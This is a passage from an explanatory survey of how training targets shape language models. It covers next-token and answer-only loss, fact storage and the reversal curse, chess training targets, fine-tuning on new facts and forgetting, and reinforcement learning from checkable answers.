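Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, ran the same comparison on a different task and got the opposite result. Their training data contained simple facts about an invented world, such as "Ann's mother is Beth" and "Beth's birthplace is Leeds" (the names are illustrative). It also contained combined statements, such as "Ann's mother's birthplace is Leeds", which never name Beth. The test uses combined questions about people who appear only in the simple facts. To answer, the model has to identify the mother and then recall her birthplace before it writes a word.

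Ordinary transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, got at most 1.2% of these questions right under either loss. Zhang and Chen therefore designed their own small models, which process the text through the same layers twice and feed the intermediate person from the first pass into the second as if it were a word in the text. With answer-only loss, the most reliable designs finished every training run with 96 to 100% accuracy. With next-token loss, one of these designs finished with anywhere from 14 to 86%, usually after reaching a higher peak, and another never got above 1%.

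The complete failure comes from one training target. After reading "Ann's mother's", that model has to identify the mother as Beth. But the next word in the text is "birthplace", so next-token loss trains the model at that position to predict what people mention about mothers. When the researchers removed only this target, accuracy peaked at 81 to 98% in all four runs, but it fell back to 13% or less by the end.

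Noise did not help here either. In the other design, the researchers changed the targets to remove the part of the training signal that depends on which sentences the training set contains. The design's average peak accuracy rose from 78% to 93%, but accuracy still declined later.

The two papers suggest that scoring the question can help or hurt, depending on what the extra targets make the model compute at each position. Neither gives a general rule for language. PrOntoQA puts all the necessary facts in the prompt, whereas the invented world requires a model to recall them from training. Zhang and Chen's networks also have only about 3.4 million parameters and an unusual design.

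### Text a model can recite but not use

In the next experiment, from *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) changed the form and order of the training data but kept the facts the same. They invented 100,000 people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, and used a program to turn these details into six-sentence biographies. They then trained GPT-2-style models on all the biographies by next-token prediction, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

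| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences always in the same order | 9.7% |
| Five per person, reworded, in the same order | 41% |
| Five per person, same wording, in shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five per person, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

The model in the top row had memorised the biographies almost perfectly: given the text up to one of the six facts, it predicted the first token of that fact more than 99% of the time. After fine-tuning, it could also answer the questions it had trained on, but it mostly failed on questions about the other half of the people. Its accuracy was highest on birth dates, at 33%, which always came right after the name in the biographies. A model five times larger, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also mostly failed.

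To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations. They ran biographies through the model and tried to read the person's employer at several points. In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe's accuracy was about 2%, close to chance, until the word just before the employer, where it rose to nearly 100%. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was close to 100% before any of the six facts had appeared. A second kind of probe used only the person's name as input, and its accuracy closely matched how well each model could answer questions after fine-tuning.

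So the first model had stored the facts but hadn't linked them to the name alone. By the time a biography gets to the employer, the model has already read the birth date, birth city, university and major. With 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 cities, there are over 13 million combinations for 100,000 people, and fewer than one person in a hundred shares both with anyone else. A model can therefore get the employer right by storing "whoever was born on this date in this city works at Meta". Its loss on the training text is as low as that of a model that stores the employer under the person's name, but the two answer very differently when a question gives only the name. If the sentences are shuffled, the employer is sometimes the first fact after the name, so a model that has linked the two gets a lower loss.

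Mixing the questions into the training data from the start also works. When the data had one biography per person and questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. That run used about four questions for every biography, far more than is usual in pretraining. The model first learned the answers about the people in the training questions, then their biographies, and only later learned to answer questions about the others. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test. The result doesn't show that the question format is special, because a question like "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" puts the name right next to the fact, as shuffling the biographies sometimes does.

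Varied text about some people even helps a model answer questions about others. When the researchers added five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these new people, accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the original group's biographies hadn't changed. Adding ordinary books and Wikipedia text instead didn't have this effect.

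Switching the training target to masked language modelling, in which the model fills in randomly hidden words using the text on both sides, did not solve the problem. The model learned birth dates and majors well but did poorly on the rest, apparently because the easiest clue to a hidden word is often a neighbouring word. For example, "WA" is a strong clue to the city of Bellevue, so training does less to make the model link the city to the person.

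Real pretraining data state well-known facts many times in many wordings, so the 9.7% figure is most relevant to facts that appear once or always in the same form. The facts in the biographies were also random, and the models had learned no other language or knowledge beforehand, so the result may not apply to adding facts to a model already trained on much of the web.

### Learning "A is B" and being asked about B

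Word order matters in another way. A model that has learned "A is the father of B" may be unable to say who the father of B is. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. Swapping the two sides of a true sentence doesn't always give another true sentence. For example, "Every felpus is slow" doesn't imply that everything slow is a felpus. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts a reversed question as a fair test only if the original fact supports an answer to it.

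The model may fail because it has not learned that "father" and "son" are inverses, or because it has learned this but still cannot recall the fact backwards. To distinguish these explanations, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about invented families. For most families, the text gave each relationship in both directions. For 500 test families, it gave only one direction, such as "A is the father of B". After next-token training, the researchers fine-tuned the models on questions about the other families.

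Suppose the text contains "A is the father of B". The models correctly answered more than 95% of questions like "Who is the son of A?". The text never states that relation, but the names stay in the same order, with A in the question and B as the answer. Accuracy peaked at about 50% on questions like "Who is the father of B?", which use the stated relation but reverse the names. The same gap appeared for symmetric relations, such as "friend". These have no inverse word to learn, so a failure to learn inverses is unlikely to explain the gap.

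The loss itself suggests why. In "A is the father of B", next-token prediction scores the probability of B given A, and never the probability of A given B. In principle the model's probabilities settle both, by Bayes' rule:

$$p(A\mid B)=\frac{p(A)\,p(B\mid A)}{\sum_{A'}p(A')\,p(B\mid A')}$$

Here $p(B\mid A)$ is the probability that the father's sentence ends with B. But using this formula requires trying every possible father $A'$, and the invented names allow up to a million. Nothing in training makes the network do that search when it reads B.

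The remedy is similar to the one for the biographies. The text also gave each person's job in both orders, as in "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A", and the gap between the two kinds of question nearly disappeared for these facts. A diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words in any order, did not have the gap. Fine-tuning on questions about other families did not remove it, even though many of those questions gave the names in reverse order.

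A model can score well on the test families without learning a general rule about fathers and sons. With 2,000 training families, the models failed almost completely when a prompt introduced two new names, stated that one was the father of the other and asked for the inverse. With more families, this ability appeared quite suddenly. Varying the text again helped. With 10,000 families, it raised accuracy at completing such inverse statements from 13.5% with one version of each family's text to 95% with ten. Zhu and colleagues ran most experiments only once, so the exact thresholds are less certain than the gap between the two orders.

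### Copying a chess move or judging it

Chess is useful for these experiments because a computer can judge every possible answer. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) compares three training targets. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess programs, evaluate every legal move in each position. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, has 15.3 billion evaluations. They then trained models to predict Stockfish's preferred move, its estimate of the chance of winning from a position, or its estimate of that chance after a particular move.

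All three targets come from the same source, so the experiment compares different kinds of reference answers. None of the targets involves predicting human moves. The table shows results for models with 9 million parameters. The Elo columns give each model's lead over the move predictor in rating points, based on games among the three models.

| Target | Puzzles solved | Elo lead, same games | Elo lead, same number of data points |
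|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's preferred move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 492 | 252 |

The puzzle scores and the first Elo column come from models trained on the same million games. This favors the model that predicts the value of each move, because a position has about 30 legal moves, each supplying a training example, but only one preferred move. When each model was trained on 40 million examples instead, the lead from predicting move values fell from 492 Elo points to 252, which corresponds to scoring about 81% of the available game points rather than 94%. The models trained on the two kinds of value now performed about equally. The amount of data therefore accounts for roughly half of the original lead.

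Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the other half reflects lost information. Recording only the best move doesn't show whether the second-best was nearly as good or a blunder, and they expect that a model trained on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would largely catch up. They didn't test this. The value models also use more computation during play. They evaluate every legal move and choose the best, which takes about 30 runs per turn, while the move predictor runs once. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself rather than from Stockfish data, shows a similar pattern. Without searching ahead, it solved 56.1% of the puzzles with the part of its network that proposes moves and 82.0% with the part that evaluates positions. Some of the remaining lead may therefore come from the extra computation.

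The value target also doesn't teach a model which moves are legal. When free to choose any move that the notation allows, the move predictor picked a legal one at least 99.5% of the time, while the model trained on the value of each move did so in 0.5% of ordinary test positions. This happened because Stockfish had never evaluated an illegal move, so training had never corrected the model's output for one. In actual play, the software offered this model only legal moves.

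The largest value model, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of the puzzles and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people. It was still weaker than Stockfish, which solved 99.8%. The researchers think a model trained this way is unlikely to do much better than the program that supplied its targets.

### How a predictor can outplay its sources

A model that predicts human chess moves can play better than the humans it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models with 50 million parameters on the written records of online chess games, one character at a time. The models were given no board, rules or ratings. The model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players up to 1300 both played at around 1500. A model trained on players up to 1500 didn't surpass those players.

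The improvement depends on a setting called temperature, which changes how software picks from a model's probabilities. At a temperature of $\tau$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and at a temperature near zero the software almost always picks the most probable option. Suppose three players face the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake that the other two don't make.

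| | Best move | Mistake 1 | Mistake 2 | Mistake 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Player 2 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Player 3 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Best predictor of all three | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Same predictor, temperature 0.5 | 57% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Same predictor, temperature 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The predictor with the lowest loss reproduces the players' average move probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 it picks the best move as often as they do on average. If every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, this predictor can't score higher than the best player, because its expected score is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature turns the average into a majority vote. Because the players agree on the good move but make different mistakes, the vote picks the good move.

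As predicted, the chess models surpassed the players in their data only at low temperatures. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised the chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per move, and by much more in a few positions, presumably ones where a single player might blunder. Zhang and colleagues also found less variety in the moves of players rated up to 1500, which may be why the model trained on their games didn't surpass them. They see a 1000-rated player as something like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but doubt that a 1500-rated player resembles a 2000-rated player in the same way.

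The vote can also make the results worse. If all three players in the example made the same mistake 60% of the time, a low temperature would select that mistake nearly every time. The same would happen with the web pages where 60% of writers name Sydney as the capital of Australia. The vote also doesn't produce moves that none of the players would have found, and the researchers say their results are no evidence of new abstract reasoning. The gain comes from how software uses the probabilities, so it isn't specific to next-token prediction. A model trained on an answer key with scattered mistakes would benefit too.

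*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, examined what happens when people know about different things. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 on text that simulated experts wrote about fictional people and places, so the model had already learned English but none of the facts. When each of 100 experts had a random 20% of the facts right and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero.

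They call this denoising and distinguish it from selection, which works when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. A model that copies the mixture will answer a legal or medical question correctly with probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1$, or 82%. Either expert alone would average 50% over the two fields, so the model beats both without any change in temperature. If the two wrote equally often about both fields, the model would also average 50%. In the experiments, selection gave high accuracy even when each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept largely to their own subjects.

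Abreu and colleagues also describe the possibility of combining facts that no single expert knows together. One expert might know who Ann's mother is, and another might know where that woman was born. A model could then say where Ann's mother was born, which neither expert could, but only if it has learned to chain the two facts. Ordinary transformers failed to do this in Zhang and Chen's experiments.

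## Teaching a trained model new facts

Developers often want a trained model to answer questions about material that was not in its pretraining data, such as last month's news or a company's accounts. One option is continued pretraining, or more next-token prediction, on the documents themselves. The other is to write questions and answers about the documents and fine-tune the model on those. *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) points out that raw continued pretraining has no boundary between a prompt and a target, so it gives the model no practice at answering. The paper's own method falls between the two options. It trains the model to produce the document's text in response to an instruction, and computes the loss only on that text.

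Most of the models in the previous section started from random parameters. A trained model can forget old facts as it learns new ones, so a fair comparison has to measure both.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar answers

To study how a model learns new facts, researchers first have to find out which facts it already has. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) collected 170 answers to each question from PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, varying the examples in the prompt and sampling most of the answers at random. They called a fact "highly known" if the model's most probable answer was right with every set of examples, and "unknown" if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They called the facts in between "maybe known" or "weakly known".

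They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known answers and few of the unknown ones. Deleting the unknown questions made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes the model had memorised every answer, and the unknown ones had done clear damage. A simple formula fits the test accuracy, in percent, quite well:

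$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned so far, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. If half of the training facts are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well should lower its score to 36.4%.

Training on unknown facts made the model worse at answering questions even about facts it already knew well. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered 55.8% of the highly known test questions, compared with 98.4% after 50 passes on highly known facts.

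Training on maybe-known facts worked best. It beat training on highly known facts by three points overall and by ten points on maybe-known test questions, which suggests that fine-tuning helps a model produce answers it could previously give only some of the time. Gekhman and colleagues say their results support the view that models get most of their facts from pretraining and learn to use them in fine-tuning. The experiment supports the claim about fine-tuning better than the claim about pretraining, because no version of the model was trained on documents containing the unknown facts.

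### How new facts push out old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a cleaner split. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 questions with highly known answers and 8,000 with unknown answers. They measured forgetting by testing the model's accuracy on a third group of highly known facts, which they had kept out of training.

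In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy fell by about 15 points as the model began to learn the new facts, then levelled off once it had learned them all. In a control run without the new facts, held-out accuracy stayed high, so the drop comes from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. Larger models from the Qwen and Llama families followed the same pattern.

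The researchers also trained only certain parts of the network. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately and, according to earlier research, hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

| Training | New facts | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
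| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All parameters, no new facts | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

So a developer who only wants to teach the format can train the attention layers and lose very little. For a developer who also wants to teach new facts, Kaplan and colleagues propose self-distillation. They train the model for one pass on known facts, keep a frozen copy, and then train on everything with a penalty for moving away from the copy's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence. With this penalty, held-out accuracy fell only about two points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it. Penalties that keep the parameters close to their old values worked much less well.

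Self-distillation also helped on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions in which facts appear only incidentally. Standard fine-tuning on 15,000 Alpaca examples lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 7.4 points from its peak, while self-distillation lowered it by 1.7 points without reducing the quality of the responses.

### Which facts suffer

One popular explanation of this damage is that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a model to answer confidently whether or not it has the information. Another is that the model runs out of capacity. Kaplan and colleagues tested both by inventing places and assigning each to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million new facts, its score on held-out facts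 about real places fell by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names, and by at most four when they had codes. Neither explanation would explain why the form of the name matters so much.

The researchers account for it with a simple model of memory. Each subject has a key vector $k$, each answer has a vector $u$, and the network stores the sum of the products of the two. A training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ then changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

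$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,\,k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan toward Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. In tests with 10,000 new facts and partly scrambled names, forgetting rose from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names' internal representations became more like those of real cities. The account predicts this order but not the size of the effect. Even the random codes had a similarity of 0.45 to real cities, against 0.71 for the name-like places.

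All these experiments used questions and answers, but next-token prediction alone can cause similar damage. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers by next-token prediction on invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, and then continued with biographies of new people. Accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced the final loss of knowledge but not the initial drop.

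Their study of the earlier training helps explain why new facts are hard to add later. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each university is. Accuracy then plateaued, and the plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During this plateau, the attention layers formed the connections that let a name retrieve a stored fact. The models learned about individuals only after the plateau, and at the same moment they began to make confident wrong predictions about people who were not in the data. Further training on new people has to undo that misplaced confidence first, and it damages old knowledge in the meantime.

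Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the mix of familiar and unfamiliar facts also matters. They taught Qwen 2.5 about a set of invented people by continued pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions about birth year, death year, university and major. When every question about one attribute concerned an unfamiliar person, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for familiar people. Accuracy on real-world questions also fell. Even a few unfamiliar facts seriously reduced accuracy if the training set had no familiar facts of the same kind, but the decline was gradual at first if some familiar ones remained.

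Attention to the person's name had weakened in the damaged models. A plausible explanation is that when a model retrieves nothing for the name, training pushes it to guess from the wording of the question. Adding a small amount of familiar material at the end of training restored much of the attention and the accuracy.

This seems to conflict with Zucchet and colleagues, who found that attention patterns hardly changed and reproduced the damage in a tiny network with no attention layers. But there may be two effects, with a model first learning to ignore names and later overwriting what it had stored under them. Dang and colleagues usually trained for three passes, too few to learn most of the new facts, and saw the worst harm when no familiar facts of the same kind were present. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, half of the questions were familiar, and the harm came later, while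 the model was storing the new answers.

### Documents, rewordings and questions

Since both kinds of training can damage old knowledge, the choice between them depends largely on how well each one teaches. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of training text on Llama 3.1 8B, and *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did the same on Qwen2.5-7B. In both papers, a language model wrote the rewordings and question-answer pairs from the original documents, and the trained models answered test questions without being given the documents.

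| Training text | Obscure Wikipedia facts | Facts from company filings | SQuAD passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% | 31.3% |
| Raw documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | – |
| Reworded documents | 25.7% | 43.9% | 86.9% |
| Question-answer pairs | 47.9% | 44.2% | 89.6% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% | 90.3% |
| Seven fixed prompts (SPA) | – | – | 91.3% |
| None, but the document is in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% | 91.4% |

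The first two columns come from Lin, Berges and colleagues and the third from Tang and colleagues. In Active Reading, the generating model first proposes ways to study a particular document, such as putting its events on a timeline or linking them to related facts, and then writes new text using each one. SPA uses the same seven prompts for every document to generate text such as mind maps, case studies, dialogues and implications.

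Repeating the raw documents taught the least, as the biography experiments suggested. The advantage of questions over rewordings ranged from 22 points on the Wikipedia facts to 0.3 on the company filings. On the Wikipedia facts, adding more rewordings or questions eventually helped little, whereas Active Reading kept improving up to four billion words. The amount of generated text can be very large relative to the information it teaches. For 200 SQuAD passages, Tang and colleagues generated about 120 million tokens, 4,000 times the length of the originals.

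All three tests consist of questions, so they resemble the question-answer training data more than they resemble a reworded document. Tang and colleagues provide a partial check, because they also trained a model on each prompt's output separately, using 22 million tokens each time. Training on text that spelled out a passage's implications gave a score of 85.5% on SQuAD, compared with 84.7% for question-answer pairs and 84.3% for invented discussions between two readers. Combining the two best kinds raised the score to 88.2%, so variety seems to matter more on SQuAD than whether the text contains questions. The ranking of methods differs on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long documents, where question-answer pairs (52.3%) narrowly beat Active Reading (51.8%) and SPA led with 57.0%.

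Who writes the questions also matters. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 on 117 recent news articles, using next-token prediction for every kind of text. Raw articles helped modestly, and varied rewordings helped much more. Question-answer text helped the most when GPT-4o wrote it, but GPT-4o had also written the test questions. When Llama 2 wrote its own training text, questions had no advantage over rewordings. The researchers kept training questions out of the test, but two sets of questions by the same writer about the same article can still cover the same details.

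*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest gap in favour of question-answering training. On multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, Mistral-7B scored 27.6% before training, 32.0% after next-token training on the articles, and 81.3% after fine-tuning on questions. The test strongly favoured the fine-tuned model, which had been trained on questions about the same passages in the same four-option format and had a special output layer for choosing an option. The model trained on articles had to predict the letter of the right answer without that practice, and its starting score was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

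Yang and colleagues also trained only small additions to the attention layers in both of their models. Kaplan and colleagues, using a different setup, found that attention-only training taught their model almost no new facts. The score of 81.3% may therefore reflect skill at spotting the right option more than knowledge of the events. Fine-tuning on questions about other events would have tested this, but Yang's paper reports no such control.

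Choi (2026), in *Autolearn*, asked for free-form answers instead. Choi trained Qwen3-14B on short science passages, either as raw text or mainly as question-answer pairs the model had written. The average share of correct answers rose from 26.9% to 29.3% with raw text and to 31.1% with question-answer pairs. The pairs did much better on a few new facts, while raw text better preserved what the model could already answer. The test had only 21 questions, so the averages are weak evidence.

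*Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026), by contrast, reports gains of 9.4% to 14.1% on medical, legal and financial tests from continued pretraining, while more passes of supervised fine-tuning added little. But the continued pretraining used new text, whereas the extra passes only repeated the old examples. The result shows that repetition can't supply missing facts, but it leaves open whether documents teach a given fact better than questions about it do.

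When Lin, Berges and colleagues added 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles to the Active Reading data, recall of the original facts dropped substantially. They recovered it by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. At this scale, teaching a model new facts looked a lot like pretraining, even though the text was synthetic.

### Making memorised facts usable

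The experiments so far mostly treat storing a fact and answering with it as one skill. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) taught the two one after the other. They invented 100 pairs for each of five relations, such as that between a person and their mother. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to memorise the pairs by next-token prediction, with a meaningless token in place of the relation, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then fine-tuned it on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

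After 20 passes of memorisation, the model produced the right name for 36% of ordinary test questions. A single pass of fine-tuning on half of the pairs, with one wording of the question, raised this to 76% on wordings the model had not trained on. Ten wordings raised it to 91%. For the relation between books and authors, one pair and one wording were enough to reach 76%, although this took eight passes. After fine-tuning, the model could also recall the memorised facts in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

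Fine-tuning worked better when the model had memorised the facts more thoroughly. When the model had recalled only 48% of the author pairs with the meaningless token, fine-tuning brought it to 35% on new wordings. When it had recalled all of them after ten passes, fine-tuning brought it to 98%. A model can therefore store a fact that it rarely gives when questioned, and a little supervised training can make many such facts available at once. In these cases, most of the information in the answer came from next-token prediction.

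Fine-tuning helped much less with the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li's model memorised, probably because that model had not linked the facts to the name alone. In the rote pairs, only the name and the meaningless token come before the answer, so the model has to link the answer to the name. Fine-tuning also failed to make the facts usable when Wu and colleagues left out the token and had the model memorise bare pairs of names. With the token included, fine-tuning moved its internal representation closer to those of the real questions but not to those of unrelated ones, which suggests that fine-tuning works by giving the token a meaning.

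The stored pair doesn't determine what that meaning will be. After the model had memorised pairs of mothers and children, the researchers fine-tuned it on 50 statements that one member of a pair was abusing the other. The model then made the same accusation about the remaining 50 pairs, while still answering the harmless question correctly. So a model's fluent answers about a stored pair don't show that the training text stated the relation.

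Memorised facts were also of limited use for reasoning. Accuracy on reversed questions, such as who someone's child is, rose from zero to 26% after the model was trained on reversed examples for some of the pairs. Accuracy on questions that combine two facts rose from 14% to 36%, but only after the model had spent 20 passes memorising the first fact. When the prompt contained the necessary facts, the model correctly answered all of the reversed questions and 95% of the combined ones.

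## Using correct answers as rewards

Supervised fine-tuning treats a reference answer as text for the model to reproduce. Developers can instead use the answer only to check the model's work. They do this in reinforcement learning from checkable answers, where the model writes its own attempts at a question and a program compares each final answer with the reference. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the model to maximize its average reward. For programming problems, the checking program runs tests on the model's code instead.

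### Four attempts at one sum

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, the reference answer is 408, and the software samples four attempts from the model.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 17 × 25 = 425, 425 − 17 = 408 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 17 × 20 = 350, 17 × 4 = 58, 350 + 58 = 408 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, 340 + 58 = 398 | 0 | −1.73 |

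The last column follows GRPO, a widely used algorithm that Hou, An and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Memorization to Absorption*. It compares each reward $R_i$ with the other rewards for the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The optimizer then raises the probability of every token in the three successful attempts and lowers it for every token in the failed one, in proportion to the advantage. The algorithm also limits how much a single update can gain by changing these probabilities.

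The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so the update makes "17 × 20 = 350" more likely, because the third attempt's two errors cancel and its final answer is correct. The update also makes the correct "340" in the last attempt less likely. Over many questions, wrong steps lead to wrong answers more often than right steps do, so most of these mistaken updates should average out. If all four attempts had failed or all four had succeeded, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

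Supervised fine-tuning on the same sum needs a target text. If that text is the first solution in the table, training makes its exact wording more likely and the second solution, which is just as good, less likely. Reinforcement learning needs only the correct answer, 408, and leaves the method and wording to the model. But it provides only one reward for a whole attempt, while supervised training provides a target for every token.

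### Cross-entropy as a kind of reward

The two kinds of training are more closely related than they look. Take one context, and let $\pi(a)$ be the model's probability for token $a$ and $x$ the target. Minimising cross-entropy means following the gradient of $\log\pi(x)$, which is the direction in which small changes to the parameters raise it fastest. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, rewrite this gradient as a sum over the whole vocabulary:

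$$\nabla\log\pi(x)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{1}[a=x]}{\pi(a)}}_{\text{reward}}\,\nabla\log\pi(a)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[a=x]$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token, so only the target's term remains, and its two factors of $\pi$ cancel. The right-hand side is also the formula for a reinforcement-learning update in which the model samples one token and immediately receives a reward. Cross-entropy training therefore has the same gradient, on average, as reinforcement learning in which the target's reward is one divided by its probability and every other token's reward is zero. The other tokens get no penalty and become less likely only because the probabilities must add up to 1.

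If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, the token gets a reward of 2 in half of the samples. At a probability of 0.01, it gets a reward of 100 in one sample out of 100. The larger reward exactly makes up for the rarity. With a fixed reward of 1, the push toward the target at a probability of 0.01 is only a hundredth as strong as with cross-entropy.

The same identity holds if we treat a whole solution as one action. Supervised fine-tuning is then reinforcement learning that rewards a single exact wording. A model that gives each of a solution's 300 tokens a probability of 0.9 would write that solution about once in 50 trillion attempts. Cross-entropy can still train the model on that solution, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model sometimes writes on its own.

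Hou and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried to teach a model new facts, because every attempt at an unfamiliar question failed. They first fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about the documents, then added the reference answer to each group of attempts. With four failed attempts and one reference answer, the mean reward is 0.2. Their advantage is the reward minus this mean, without the division by the standard deviation, so the reference answer gets 0.8 and each failed attempt gets −0.2. For the reference answer, the update is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by its advantage, which shrinks to zero as the model's own attempts succeed. Hou and colleagues report that the method did about as well as supervised fine-tuning on questions about single facts and much better on questions that combine facts or require an inference from them.

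Wu, Wang and colleagues used the identity to design new pretraining objectives. One changes the target's reward to

$$\left(\frac{1}{\pi(x)}\right)^{(1-\pi(x))^{\beta}}$$

which is ordinary cross-entropy when $\beta=0$. For a target with a probability of 0.5, the reward rises from 2 to 2.28 at $\beta=-0.25$ and falls to 1.63 at $\beta=0.5$. The negative setting makes the model's predictions more concentrated, and the positive setting leaves them more spread out. Another objective keeps the standard reward for the target but penalises wrong tokens outside the model's top 100.

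The researchers pretrained models on 500 billion tokens with each objective, trained them on another 100 billion tokens of text with more reasoning in it, and then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The 10-billion-parameter model does worse than the smaller one because it uses only about half a billion of its parameters for each token.

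| Pretraining objective | 4 billion | 10 billion | 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 20.5% | 14.4% | 34.8% |
| More concentrated ($\beta=-0.25$) | 21.3% | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| More spread out ($\beta=0.5$) | 21.4% | 14.5% | 32.4% |
| Penalty for unlikely wrong tokens | 21.3% | 16.5% | 36.0% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that concentrated predictions are the better starting point for reinforcement learning, although one might expect a model with more varied predictions to find more solutions. The results for the two larger models support their conclusion, but in the smallest model both settings of $\beta$ did equally well. Most of the gains are one or two points, so repeated runs could change the ranking.

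### Does fine-tuning only memorise?

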